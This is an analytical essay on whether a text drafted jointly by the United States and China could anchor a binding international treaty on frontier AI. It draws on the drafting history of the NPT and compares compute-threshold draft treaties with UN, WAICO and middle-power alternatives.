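# Whether a US–China co-drafted text could anchor a binding frontier AI agreement

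## How a treaty drafted by two powers becomes a treaty for all

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. People who want a binding international agreement on it disagree about who should write the first draft. One proposal is for the United States and China to agree on a text between themselves and then open it to every other state. This would follow the example of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which limits nuclear weapons to five recognised states and promises the others peaceful nuclear technology and talks on disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote its core in private during the Cold War, and more than 180 states have since joined.

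In a great-power-first sequence, the leading powers agree on a treaty text between themselves before opening it to all other states. They present this co-drafted text as their joint proposal, either as a single document or as two identical ones. The text anchors a wider treaty if later parties accept its obligations as the core of that treaty.

### From private talks to a treaty in force

The sequence starts with a private agreement between two governments that may trust each other very little. In 1965 Washington and Moscow each had a draft non-proliferation treaty of its own, and the drafts clashed over NATO. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, an official history, names the main obstacle as a plan for a nuclear force that the NATO allies would share. Moscow saw the plan as a way to give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. Washington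 had to drop it before a treaty could move, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified documents. (The collection rests largely on State Department files, so the Soviet side of the story comes mainly through American eyes.)

Private talks began in the autumn of 1966. By the end of the year, the negotiators had tentatively agreed on the central rule that states with nuclear weapons would not hand them on and states without them would not acquire them. The United States then consulted its allies at length. It passed their questions and its own answers to Moscow, which did not challenge them.

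The next step is a joint or identical draft. On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted the same text, a preamble and eight articles, to a disarmament committee in Geneva. *Disarmament and Related Matters*, a chapter of the United Nations yearbook for 1967, records that Article III, on inspections, was blank because the two sides could not agree on a formula. A co-drafted text can evidently go to other states before it is complete. The rest of the draft was also open to negotiation. In *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, President Lyndon Johnson (1967) offered it to all governments for consideration and to the committee for negotiation. An American diplomatic note from the same month, now in the National Security Archive, likewise recommended the draft "for discussion and negotiation".

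The wider forum then amends the draft. In this case the forum was the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, whose members came from NATO, the Soviet bloc and the non-aligned countries, though France left its seat empty. The draft grew there from eight articles to eleven, and one delegate attributed many of the changes to members' proposals. But Washington and Moscow had set up the committee by bilateral agreement in 1961, according to a U.S. Department of State history of arms control, and they chaired it together while it amended their draft. A US–China text on AI would not automatically have that advantage.

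A joint draft of March 1968 went to the UN General Assembly, where further debate and revision produced a seventh version. On 12 June the Assembly commended the text by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), a reprint by the American Society of International Law. In that vote, which bound no state, the Assembly asked the American, British and Soviet governments to open the treaty for signature. Those three and 59 other states signed it on 1 July 1968.

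Signature alone did not make them parties either. Where a treaty requires ratification, a state that signs shows that it intends to continue the treaty-making process, and must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It consents to be bound only when it ratifies. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the gap between the two gives a government time to win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty needs. Events can also intervene during that time. Johnson sent the NPT to the Senate eight days after the signing ceremony, but Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August, and the Senate adjourned without a vote. Richard Nixon, the next president, asked again in February 1969, and the Senate agreed in March.

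A treaty enters into force when it starts to bind the states that have ratified it, and each treaty sets its own condition for this. Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and forty other signatories. The NPT met this condition on 5 March 1970, about three and a half years after the private talks began.

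The last step, accession, has no end date. Any state that had not signed by then could still accede, which means joining a treaty that others have already negotiated and signed. (The term is also used more loosely for when a state that did not help draft a treaty joins it later.) France and China, both nuclear powers before 1968, joined only in the 1990s. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three developed nuclear weapons.

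### What makes a text binding

A joint statement can come out of the same private talks as a treaty and carry the same two signatures, yet create no legal duties. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies the rules for making treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law. A treaty may consist of one document or several related ones, so two identical texts could form a single treaty. Once it is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law to justify failing to do so.

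A text is a treaty, rather than a political statement, if the parties intended it to create legal rights and duties, and its title is weak evidence of that intent. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they did not intend to be bound. The United Nations Treaty Collection's guide gives the Rio Declaration of 1992 as an example, but it also cites the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, between the United Kingdom and China, as a treaty. A US–China "declaration" on AI could therefore be binding, while an "accord" could be only a statement of hopes. To tell which, one would have to read the terms and find out what the two governments meant by them.

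A binding treaty can still allow withdrawal and be hard to enforce. Under Article X of the NPT, a party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the National Security Archive counts the lack of enforcement provisions among the treaty's weaknesses. The benefits of a binding text are more modest. It creates a legal duty that other parties can point to, and it usually requires ratification, which forces a government to get its legislature and domestic laws behind its promise. Ratification may matter more for AI than it did for warheads, because a treaty places its duties on states while private companies build most of the models, so a government that signed would still need the power at home to make its companies comply.

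Under the United Nations convention, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. Two powers can write rules meant for the entire world, but by signing they bind only themselves, so they have to persuade other states to consent.

### What an anchor has to do

An anchor text has to fix the core obligations early and firmly enough to survive later bargaining. The NPT's August 1967 draft did this well. Other states' amendments added a good deal to the treaty over the next ten months, but its first two articles, which ban transferring and acquiring nuclear weapons, kept almost the same wording.

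The treaty also has to include the states whose absence would make its rules pointless. Article IX of the NPT partly ensured this by requiring American, Soviet and British ratification before the treaty could enter into force, but France and China stayed outside for more than twenty years. France reduced the problem by telling the General Assembly that it would behave exactly as the parties did. Whether an AI treaty could survive a similar gap depends on how many states can build frontier models and how quickly others could catch up.

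The text must then offer other states something they can accept. Under the NPT, most of the world would give up a weapon that five states would keep. In return, Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises exchange of equipment and know-how, and Article VI commits all parties, including the nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Several governments still objected to what Italian policymakers called second-class status, but enough governments judged the exchange worthwhile for the treaty to reach its forty ratifications.

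It is hard for two rivals to settle the core of a treaty between themselves and still let other states shape it. The more precisely they settle it, the less they will want to reopen it, and the less a third state can change. If they leave it loose so that others can shape it, they risk losing the compromise that made their own agreement possible. In 1967 the superpowers handled this partly by accident, because the article they were stuck on stayed open while other states commented on the rest.

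Much of the world had already asked for a treaty before the superpowers began the private talks in which they drafted it, which limits how far the precedent applies. Ireland had pressed for one at the UN from 1959, and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution calling for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons.

### What an AI treaty would regulate

A treaty's core obligations have to apply to something that lawyers can define and inspectors can find. In the NPT, this was nuclear explosives and the material that goes into them. For frontier AI, the leading candidate is compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. During training, a model acquires its abilities as a computer adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to fit very large amounts of data.

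Lawmakers can regulate AI models according to how much computation their training uses. They set a training-compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), and any model whose training exceeds it comes under extra rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), a study of institutions that could govern the technology, described 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as the emerging standard. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a fifth of that threshold.

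Regulators use compute as a stand-in for what a model can do and how dangerous that might be, because developers can estimate compute before training but often discover a model's abilities only afterwards. Belfield argues that the largest training runs also need huge, expensive and visible data centres, which only a few companies can afford. That is much of the appeal of the nuclear analogy. He adds that the case weakens if better algorithms reduce the compute a capable model needs, or if developers learn to spread training over many sites.

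A fixed threshold would also soon be out of date. GPT-4 used about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and Belfield thought another jump of that size possible by 2030. Spread evenly over the seven years from 2023, that growth would be a factor of about 100 every three and a half years, roughly the time the NPT took to go from private talks to entry into force. A threshold that covered only the largest models when drafting began would, by the time the treaty took effect, cover models a hundred times smaller than the largest. The NPT's own amendment rule would be far too slow to correct this. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections.

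Open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify, are harder than others to regulate after release. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it or change its safeguards. Once the weights are public, copies sit on machines all over the world, and neither the developer nor its government can recall them. A treaty that set rules only for how companies offer their models would not cover those copies, so its drafters would have to decide whether to restrict publication itself.

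### What the answer turns on

According to official statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls them the China–US AI Dialogue. The governments have no treaty text. That month's summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), and no draft has followed.

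The sequence has yet to produce its first document, and there are rival ways to begin. A larger group of states could draft together from the start, or governments could skip the treaty and adopt similar national rules in parallel. The choice depends on several questions of fact. Would Washington and Beijing sign terms that bind them, when each regards the other as its main competitor? Do they control enough of frontier AI for their agreement to matter, and can they make private companies obey it? Verification, or checking that parties keep their obligations, would have to satisfy the two rivals first. Would the same checks then work for a hundred parties? Would the European Union and the countries of the Global South, the mostly poorer states of Africa, Asia and Latin America, accept a text they did not write, or would they see a condominium, joint rule by two powers over something that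 affects everyone?

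## The case for Washington and Beijing drafting first

Neither government has published a draft, so the case for letting them go first rests on proposals from outside both. The most complete is a fifteen-article treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They want to stop everyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. They write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and argue that no government would accept such odds from any other technology.

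The text is a model of what the United States and China might agree on, and real negotiators are expected to rewrite it. It does not prescribe the drafting procedure used for the NPT, but it shows in legal language what it would mean for the two powers to lead.

### Two seats on the council

Article III puts the treaty under an Executive Council with two initial members, the United States and China. The Council decides by consensus, so either member can block a new measure. It appoints and can dismiss the head of a technical body, which tracks chips and training runs and proposes changes to the rules. Each Council member can veto that body's decisions. Other parties may join the Council's discussions when invited, but they have no vote. Only Council members fund the regular budget.

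Washington and Beijing also control amendments. Under Article XIV, the Council must send its proposed amendments to all parties and explain them, but they take effect as soon as the Council agrees. Any party may recommend an amendment, but the Council can ignore it. A third state that joined would in effect accept in advance whatever the two later agreed on. The NPT has a far stricter rule and has never been amended. Scher and colleagues chose the narrow rule because AI changes quickly, and a treaty can respond sooner if fewer states have to approve each change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a training threshold alone for thirty days.

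Under the proposal, the Council may expand to include states with significant power or particular leverage over AI, but this is left to bargaining, with no set procedure. Changes to the governance structure need an amendment, so both founders would presumably have to approve each new member. Each new member would also bring another veto, which gives the founders a reason to keep the Council small.

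Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would be unlikely to accept it as a party to the treaty. One proposal is for Taiwan to declare itself bound by the treaty and accept inspections without joining. It already does this under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### What the two powers would forbid

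The central rule sorts training runs by the amount of computation they use.

| Computation used in training | Rule | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No report or approval | About a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost some $500,000 in 2025 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | The developer's government reports the run beforehand; American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing and the technical body may monitor it | The same chips would need two years to reach the upper limit |
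| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The ban starts at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of what Belfield described as the emerging standard and a twentieth of what GPT-4 used. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better algorithms keep raising what a given amount of computation can achieve. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit. The treaty would leave those models in use, partly because the weights of many are public, but would ban anyone from training them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

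A limit on computation alone would not hold for long. By one estimate, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. One invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut that number by a factor of about seven. Article VIII therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread over many sites, and on more efficient AI chips and ways of making them. The technical body would sort such work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and prohibited research, which they would have to stop. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. The proposal's drafters say they dislike restricting research but see no way round it.

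These limits would apply to both the United States and China, which makes the draft more equal than the NPT. It would still not be fully equal, because owners of large models built before the treaty could keep running them, and every party's medium-sized training runs would need both an American and a Chinese signature.

### How other states would come in

The draft is least developed on how other states would join. None of its fifteen articles deals with signature, accession or entry into force, although several deadlines run from the day the treaty takes effect. A government could not tell from the text how many states must ratify the treaty before that happens.

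Scher and colleagues expect a coalition that includes the United States and China to attract nearly all other states, even some reluctant ones. They cite the two countries' geopolitical influence and lead in AI, and they think governments will want an agreement once they understand the risks better. They offer no model or count of past treaties to support this forecast. In their commentary on Article III, they nearly contradict it by writing that states with large economies or armed forces will join only if the treaty suits their own security and economic interests.

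The main incentive to join is access to chips. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Article VI approves AI chip sales between parties by default and refuses sales to outsiders by default. Parties would also need permission to sell outsiders any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which includes far more than AI hardware. A state outside the treaty could still rent computing power from data centres inside it, though members could cut this off too. Even between parties, transfers of chip-making equipment need the Council's consensus, so either founder could keep a new party from building its own chip industry.

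If a state began dangerous work, whether or not it had joined the treaty, the parties would normally respond first with trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, Article XII authorises cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The parties promise not to retaliate against such actions. The stated legal basis is the right of self-defence under the UN Charter, but whether that right covers action against a data centre that has not been used in an attack is open to serious dispute.

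### A route in six stages

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty did not exist when they wrote. Their Appendix C sketches how it might develop over six stages, and they call this sketch a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

The plan opens with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese heads of state. They would promise, among other things, not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both countries would begin research on verification. In stage two, the governments would set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of major training runs. The incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 roughly fits this stage. Talks on limits would come only in stage three, when the two governments would also test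 ways to check how the other side uses its chips. The treaty would take effect in stage four. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems during the halt and then building superintelligence under controls.

Other countries would take part well before the text is finished. In stage two, some would disclose their data centres and large models, using reporting formats that the two powers had already tried, and in stage three they would make commitments. This is looser than the 1967 procedure. One could accept all of Appendix C and still want other governments to take part in the drafting from the start.

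### A treaty that waits for the danger

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty would stop frontier training immediately, so both governments would have to accept the sacrifice before they had seen the danger. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024), from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, describes a less demanding design. At least the United States and China would sign, agreeing to pause AI development once it came too close to loss of control, a situation in which no human could stop an AI system from pursuing harmful goals. The idea builds on "if-then commitments", duties that take effect only when someone finds a specified dangerous ability in a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the proposal with other treaty ideas published since 2023.

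In 2025 an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, also published on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the idea to Presidents Trump and Xi. It argues that a treaty would solve a coordination problem, because each government is reluctant to regulate alone and give the other an advantage. The treaty's limits would apply only when the danger is near, since nobody knows whether it is two years away or ten. A global network of AI safety institutes would decide whether a model is safe. Such a network already existed, but China would have to join it. Governments would use their control of computing power to make developers cooperate. The article covers other countries in a single sentence, which says that the world will follow once China and the United States lead.

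Scher and colleagues reject waiting. They argue that the field cannot reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that a limit is useful only if it applies before developers train that model. After that, a treaty would have to police how people use the model as well as how they train new ones, which is much harder. The choice between an immediate limit and a conditional one therefore depends largely on whether testers can detect the danger in advance. If they can, the conditional treaty is far easier to sign, because it requires little of either side at first. But the two governments would also have to agree, while competing, that the condition had been met, and the one in the lead would have the most reason to deny it. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a related pact of shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and argues that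 it could work without trust.

Some people who want the two powers to lead are seeking cooperation short of a treaty. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Knight and Singer (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing will determine whether AI brings shared benefits or new dangers, and that the two should cooperate on safety while they compete. The governments would compare methods for red teaming, which means attacking a model's safety controls to find weaknesses, and for measuring in a secure laboratory whether AI helps people make dangerous compounds. They would discuss how to look for risks but keep their specific findings to themselves.

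In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) criticised calls for full treaties on the ground that the two countries cannot yet agree on AI's most serious risks. His work supports private cooperation between the rivals, but not moving from that to a binding text.

### The arithmetic of few bargainers

A large negotiation can fail even when each government is likely to accept the text. If each accepts independently with probability 0.9, the probability that all accept is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for two governments and 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35, for ten. For ten governments to reach 0.81, each would have to accept with a probability of about 0.98.

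If Washington and Beijing draft first, they can trade a concession on one article for a gain on another without a third government reopening either. In a large group, any government whose consent is necessary can hold out for a special favour, and the others may each wait for someone else to grant it.

But the calculation assumes that governments decide independently, and they do not. A state that depends on American protection or Chinese trade may be almost certain to accept a text that both powers support. If eight other states always followed the two powers, the probability that all ten accept would be 0.81, the same as for the two alone. A state could also be less likely to accept the text because it resented that the two powers had written it alone.

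The calculation also gives every government the same probability of accepting, although Washington and Beijing may be the hardest to satisfy. If each of them accepted with a probability of 0.3, a text between the two would succeed 9 per cent of the time. Adding eight governments that each accepted with a probability of 0.99 would lower that only to about 8 per cent. The calculation also treats the text as fixed, but governments negotiate to change a text until they can accept it.

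The probability in the example is low mostly because every state must accept the treaty, and a treaty need not require unanimity. Suppose ten states draft together and the treaty takes effect once the United States, China and any six of the other eight have accepted it. If each state again has a 0.9 probability of accepting, the probability that the treaty takes effect is about 0.78, close to the 0.81 for two states alone.

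A narrower argument remains. Other states must still consent, so having Washington and Beijing draft first only postpones those states' decisions. The delay still helps, because a state that refuses to join a finished treaty only keeps itself out, while a state that refuses at a drafting conference run by consensus can block the text for everyone.

### Why these two

The reason for the United States and China to draft first, rather than any other two states, is that most frontier AI development happens there. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, an essay from the University of California San Diego, puts the number of frontier labs at about two dozen across both countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if both countries halted, the next competitor would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up, compared with about six months if the United States stopped alone. The argument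 is weaker for hardware. The most advanced chips come mostly from the Taiwanese company TSMC, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them. The draft's threat to withhold chips from outsiders therefore depends on companies in places that neither founder governs.

Rivals may still sign if they fear the same thing. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026), who was President Biden's national security adviser, argues that neither side can safely race ahead without engaging the other on the gravest risks. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), appeals to the precedent of rival powers containing nuclear and cyber threats.

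How well fear can sustain a treaty depends on what each government fears most. A government that most fears its rival's lead does best if it keeps building while the other stops, so it will cheat whenever it can. If both governments most fear superintelligence itself, whoever builds it, the best outcome is for both to stop, and each needs only assurance that the other has done so. Scher and colleagues believe that leaders who understood the danger would see the race as one that both sides lose. Trump's public statements fit the first case better. According to GCSP, he told reporters in July 2026 that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". Brundage and Werner (2025) appeal to a different motive in *America First Meets Safety First*, arguing that Trump had vowed to be a peacemaker and that an "AI deal" with China could define his legacy.

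Supporters also expect two governments to move faster than a conference would. Speed matters because chips spread, states may build secret data centres, and better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power. The China Focus essay adds that the institutions governing AI are still young and will become harder to shape as commercial networks expand. A commentary from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also urges both governments to move quickly. It finds some convergence in how the heads of frontier labs on both sides now talk about safety.

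The NPT only partly supports the argument from speed. It took three and a half years, and about two and a half of those came after the superpowers had agreed on their identical drafts. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of nearly fifty in three and a half years. To gain much time, Washington and Beijing would have to apply their terms to each other while everyone else was still deciding.

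A treaty that either power rejects would be close to useless. If one country stayed out, its developers would carry on while the other's stopped. Scher and colleagues conclude that any viable agreement needs both countries as parties. That means both must consent, but it doesn't show that they should write the text. A larger conference could draft a treaty that enters into force only once the United States and China ratify it, as the NPT required of its own sponsors. The case for having the two countries write the text needs a further claim, either that each government is more likely to ratify a text it wrote, or that other states could spend years on one that the two would refuse. Both are plausible, and the second seems to me the better reason for letting them go first, because if the two governments failed to agree, they would fail early, with little effort wasted.

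### What the case takes for granted

The people who make this case assert several of the facts it depends on, or support them only lightly.

- Both governments will come to want binding limits. Scher and colleagues admit that neither was worried enough in mid-2025. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, adds that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten restrictions on trade to get a mutual one.
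- Frontier AI will stay concentrated in the two countries and will go on needing thousands of specialised chips. The authors of the draft warn that a new way of building AI with far less hardware would undermine their limits.
- Each government can make its companies obey. The draft's authors point to American laws that put earlier treaties into effect, and suggest that Washington could take over private chips if it paid compensation. They give no Chinese equivalent.
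- Checks that satisfy two rival intelligence services will also work for other parties, although the draft guarantees only the United States and China everything that the technical body learns.
- Other states will join a treaty that they did not write and cannot amend, because they want chips, fear sanctions or have come to share the founders' alarm.
- No existing model is already so capable that merely running it would be dangerous. The draft mainly controls training, and its authors judged in August 2025 that the use of existing models did not obviously threaten to speed up superintelligence substantially. Negotiators would have to make that judgement again for the models of their own day.

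## The case for drafting with more states from the start

If the United States and China write the text, every other government has to react to a draft it did not choose. Two alternatives would involve other governments earlier. All states could negotiate together under the United Nations, or a smaller group could write a treaty first, leaving the major powers outside it to join later or face the group's combined leverage. That group could be middle powers, which have economic or technical weight but less than the United States or China, or it could be the United States and its allies, led by Washington.

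### Negotiating at the United Nations

A UN treaty on frontier AI could begin with a resolution of the General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote and none has a veto. The resolution would convene a negotiating conference and set its mandate. Under the Vienna Convention on treaties, such a conference adopts a text by a two-thirds majority unless it chooses another rule, and states then sign and ratify it. To ensure that the treaty covers frontier AI, the conference could require the US and China to ratify it before it enters into force.

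The best argument for this route is that a limit on frontier AI needs help from many countries that build no frontier models, because chips pass through their ports and a developer under a ban at home could rent their data centres. A government that has helped to write the inspection rules already knows what they will require of it, and it can raise objections while the text can still change. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the argument in political terms in Shanghai in July 2026, saying "Every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

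The UN has two bodies devoted to AI governance, and neither is a negotiating conference. Member states created both in August 2025 by adopting the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality. The panel reviews existing research and publishes an annual summary report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

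The United States forced a vote on appointing the panel's members, though not on the resolution. In February 2026 its representative called the panel and its sister body a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. A large majority can therefore set up a UN process over American objections, but it cannot make the United States take part.

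The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The experts warn that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

Such a panel could help with a weakness of the conditional treaty, which is that Washington and Beijing would have to agree on when to pause. Each would find it harder to dismiss a finding by forty experts from every region than a warning from its rival. But the panel would need new powers, since its mandate gives it no right to test companies' unreleased models and bars it from prescribing government policy.

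The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting of at most two days, open to governments, companies and civil society. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The session produced a summary by its co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a negotiated text.

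The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging. AI could help countries develop, but they need the capacity to build and govern it as well as access to it. Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits. Human rights need protection at every stage of an AI system's life, particularly for children. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Almost any government could accept all four points, and none limits what a developer may build.

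Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, credit the Dialogue with giving smaller countries and civil society a real hearing. More than half of the written suggestions submitted beforehand came from Asia and Africa. But they note that the Dialogue has no legal authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments, and that the United States was absent. They want it to start setting out mandatory disclosures and red lines for frontier companies. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes further, writing that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and that nobody there is discussing a treaty.

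The General Assembly also confined both bodies to non-military AI. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to limit frontier AI, because a bank and an army can use the same model. If a treaty restricted only civilian training, a government could move a forbidden training run into its defence ministry.

The resolution contains one step towards a common text. The second Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs must then consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". These will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for the two bodies, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. If the Assembly called for treaty talks that autumn, and they went as quickly as the NPT talks did after the superpowers tabled their identical drafts, the treaty would take effect in the spring of 2030. This estimate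 is optimistic because the negotiators in 1967 started with most of a treaty already on paper. The Assembly could vote for talks sooner, but so far it has no draft for negotiators to work from.

### China's multilateral position

China officially prefers the UN route. In 2025 its officials called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance and proposed a new organisation as a "useful supplement", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) reports preparations for the new organisation and a June 2026 white paper in which Beijing repeated its general support for multilateral governance. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel, China's representative asked it to treat capacity-building (help for countries with less AI of their own) as a "core issue".

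The supplement is now the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The next day, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that WAICO would answer the call of the Global South and unite the international community in developing and governing AI. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from a Slovak institute, Michael Caster notes that Xi also returned to the phrase "true multilateralism". Caster says Beijing uses the phrase to justify parallel institutions under its own leadership. Under the founding agreement, one of WAICO's functions is to align its members' governance rules and technical standards.

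WAICO's membership is broad but lopsided. In August, SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* listed 37 members, with 16 from Asia, 13 from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Europe. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any EU country. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that there were 38 founding members by November and that China was the first to approve the agreement. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications.

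China has no formal veto in WAICO. Magliveras explains that its Council decides by consensus but, failing that, can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. If all 38 ratified, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of those could carry a decision over China's objection. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, by contrast, gives each founder a veto. China's influence in WAICO would come from being the host, the proposer and the most advanced AI developer among its members.

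WAICO's functions are much weaker than its voting rules. It can match countries that need AI with those that supply it, train officials, support open-source projects and coordinate standards, all in the civilian domain. Magliveras does not mention inspecting data centres or limiting training runs among its functions. He does think it could issue legally binding principles without a new treaty, and that UN negotiators could hardly ignore them. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog proposed a stronger WAICO, with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. Veronika Blablová, also writing for CEIAS, sees WAICO mostly as a way to group AI projects that China already runs with individual countries.

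WAICO could become a place to draft if its members gave it that task, but its text would start with the backing of China and not the United States. China's stated preference also does not rule out drafting with the United States first. Beijing agreed to bilateral talks with Washington in September 2026, two months after the Shanghai ceremony, and it could present a joint text to the UN as Moscow did in 1967. It would then have to explain to its WAICO partners how starting with a private negotiation between two governments was consistent with "true multilateralism".

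### A coalition of middle powers

One reason not to wait for the United States and China is their record with each other. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), published in the week of the September summit, observes that recent talks between them had yielded little but frustration, but still recommends building channels for later. Middle powers could accept that advice and use the intervening years to write their own treaty.

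States other than the US and China could make their own treaty binding quickly by requiring only a few ratifications. Covering frontier AI is harder, because the treaty would not bind the US or China unless they joined. Its members can, however, agree to apply the same conditions to whatever foreign companies sell in their territory. An American or Chinese lab that wanted those customers would have to meet rules its own government had no vote on, and that government might then join to get a vote.

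How much this leverage can achieve depends on what the coalition asks for. A lab that earns a fifth of its profits in the member countries would probably accept safety tests and incident reports that cost it 2 per cent of its profits. It would not give up its next model to keep those customers if it expected to earn more from the model than from them. The coalition could therefore use market access to secure transparency much more easily than a ceiling on training. Market access also gives the coalition no leverage over a model that a lab trains and uses only at home.

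Controlling hardware would let a coalition limit training itself. A coalition that included the Netherlands could put conditions on the sale of ASML's chip-making machines, and if Taiwan joined, it could also put conditions on TSMC's chip production. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its security, and ASML's machines contain American components, so Washington could apply pressure in return. Cutting off supply would also not affect chips already running in American and Chinese data centres.

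Canada is one middle power calling for global AI governance. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of it an "enormous risk" at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 November 2026, according to Euronews' *Carney avisa en la APEC de un "enorme riesgo"* (2026). EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) adds that he urged governments to coordinate their oversight, and cites an AFP report that he proposed methods for monitoring AI and sharing lessons from incidents. Carney had met Xi the day before. They agreed to strengthen cooperation, according to the Canadian account of the meeting, which gives no mechanism or timetable.

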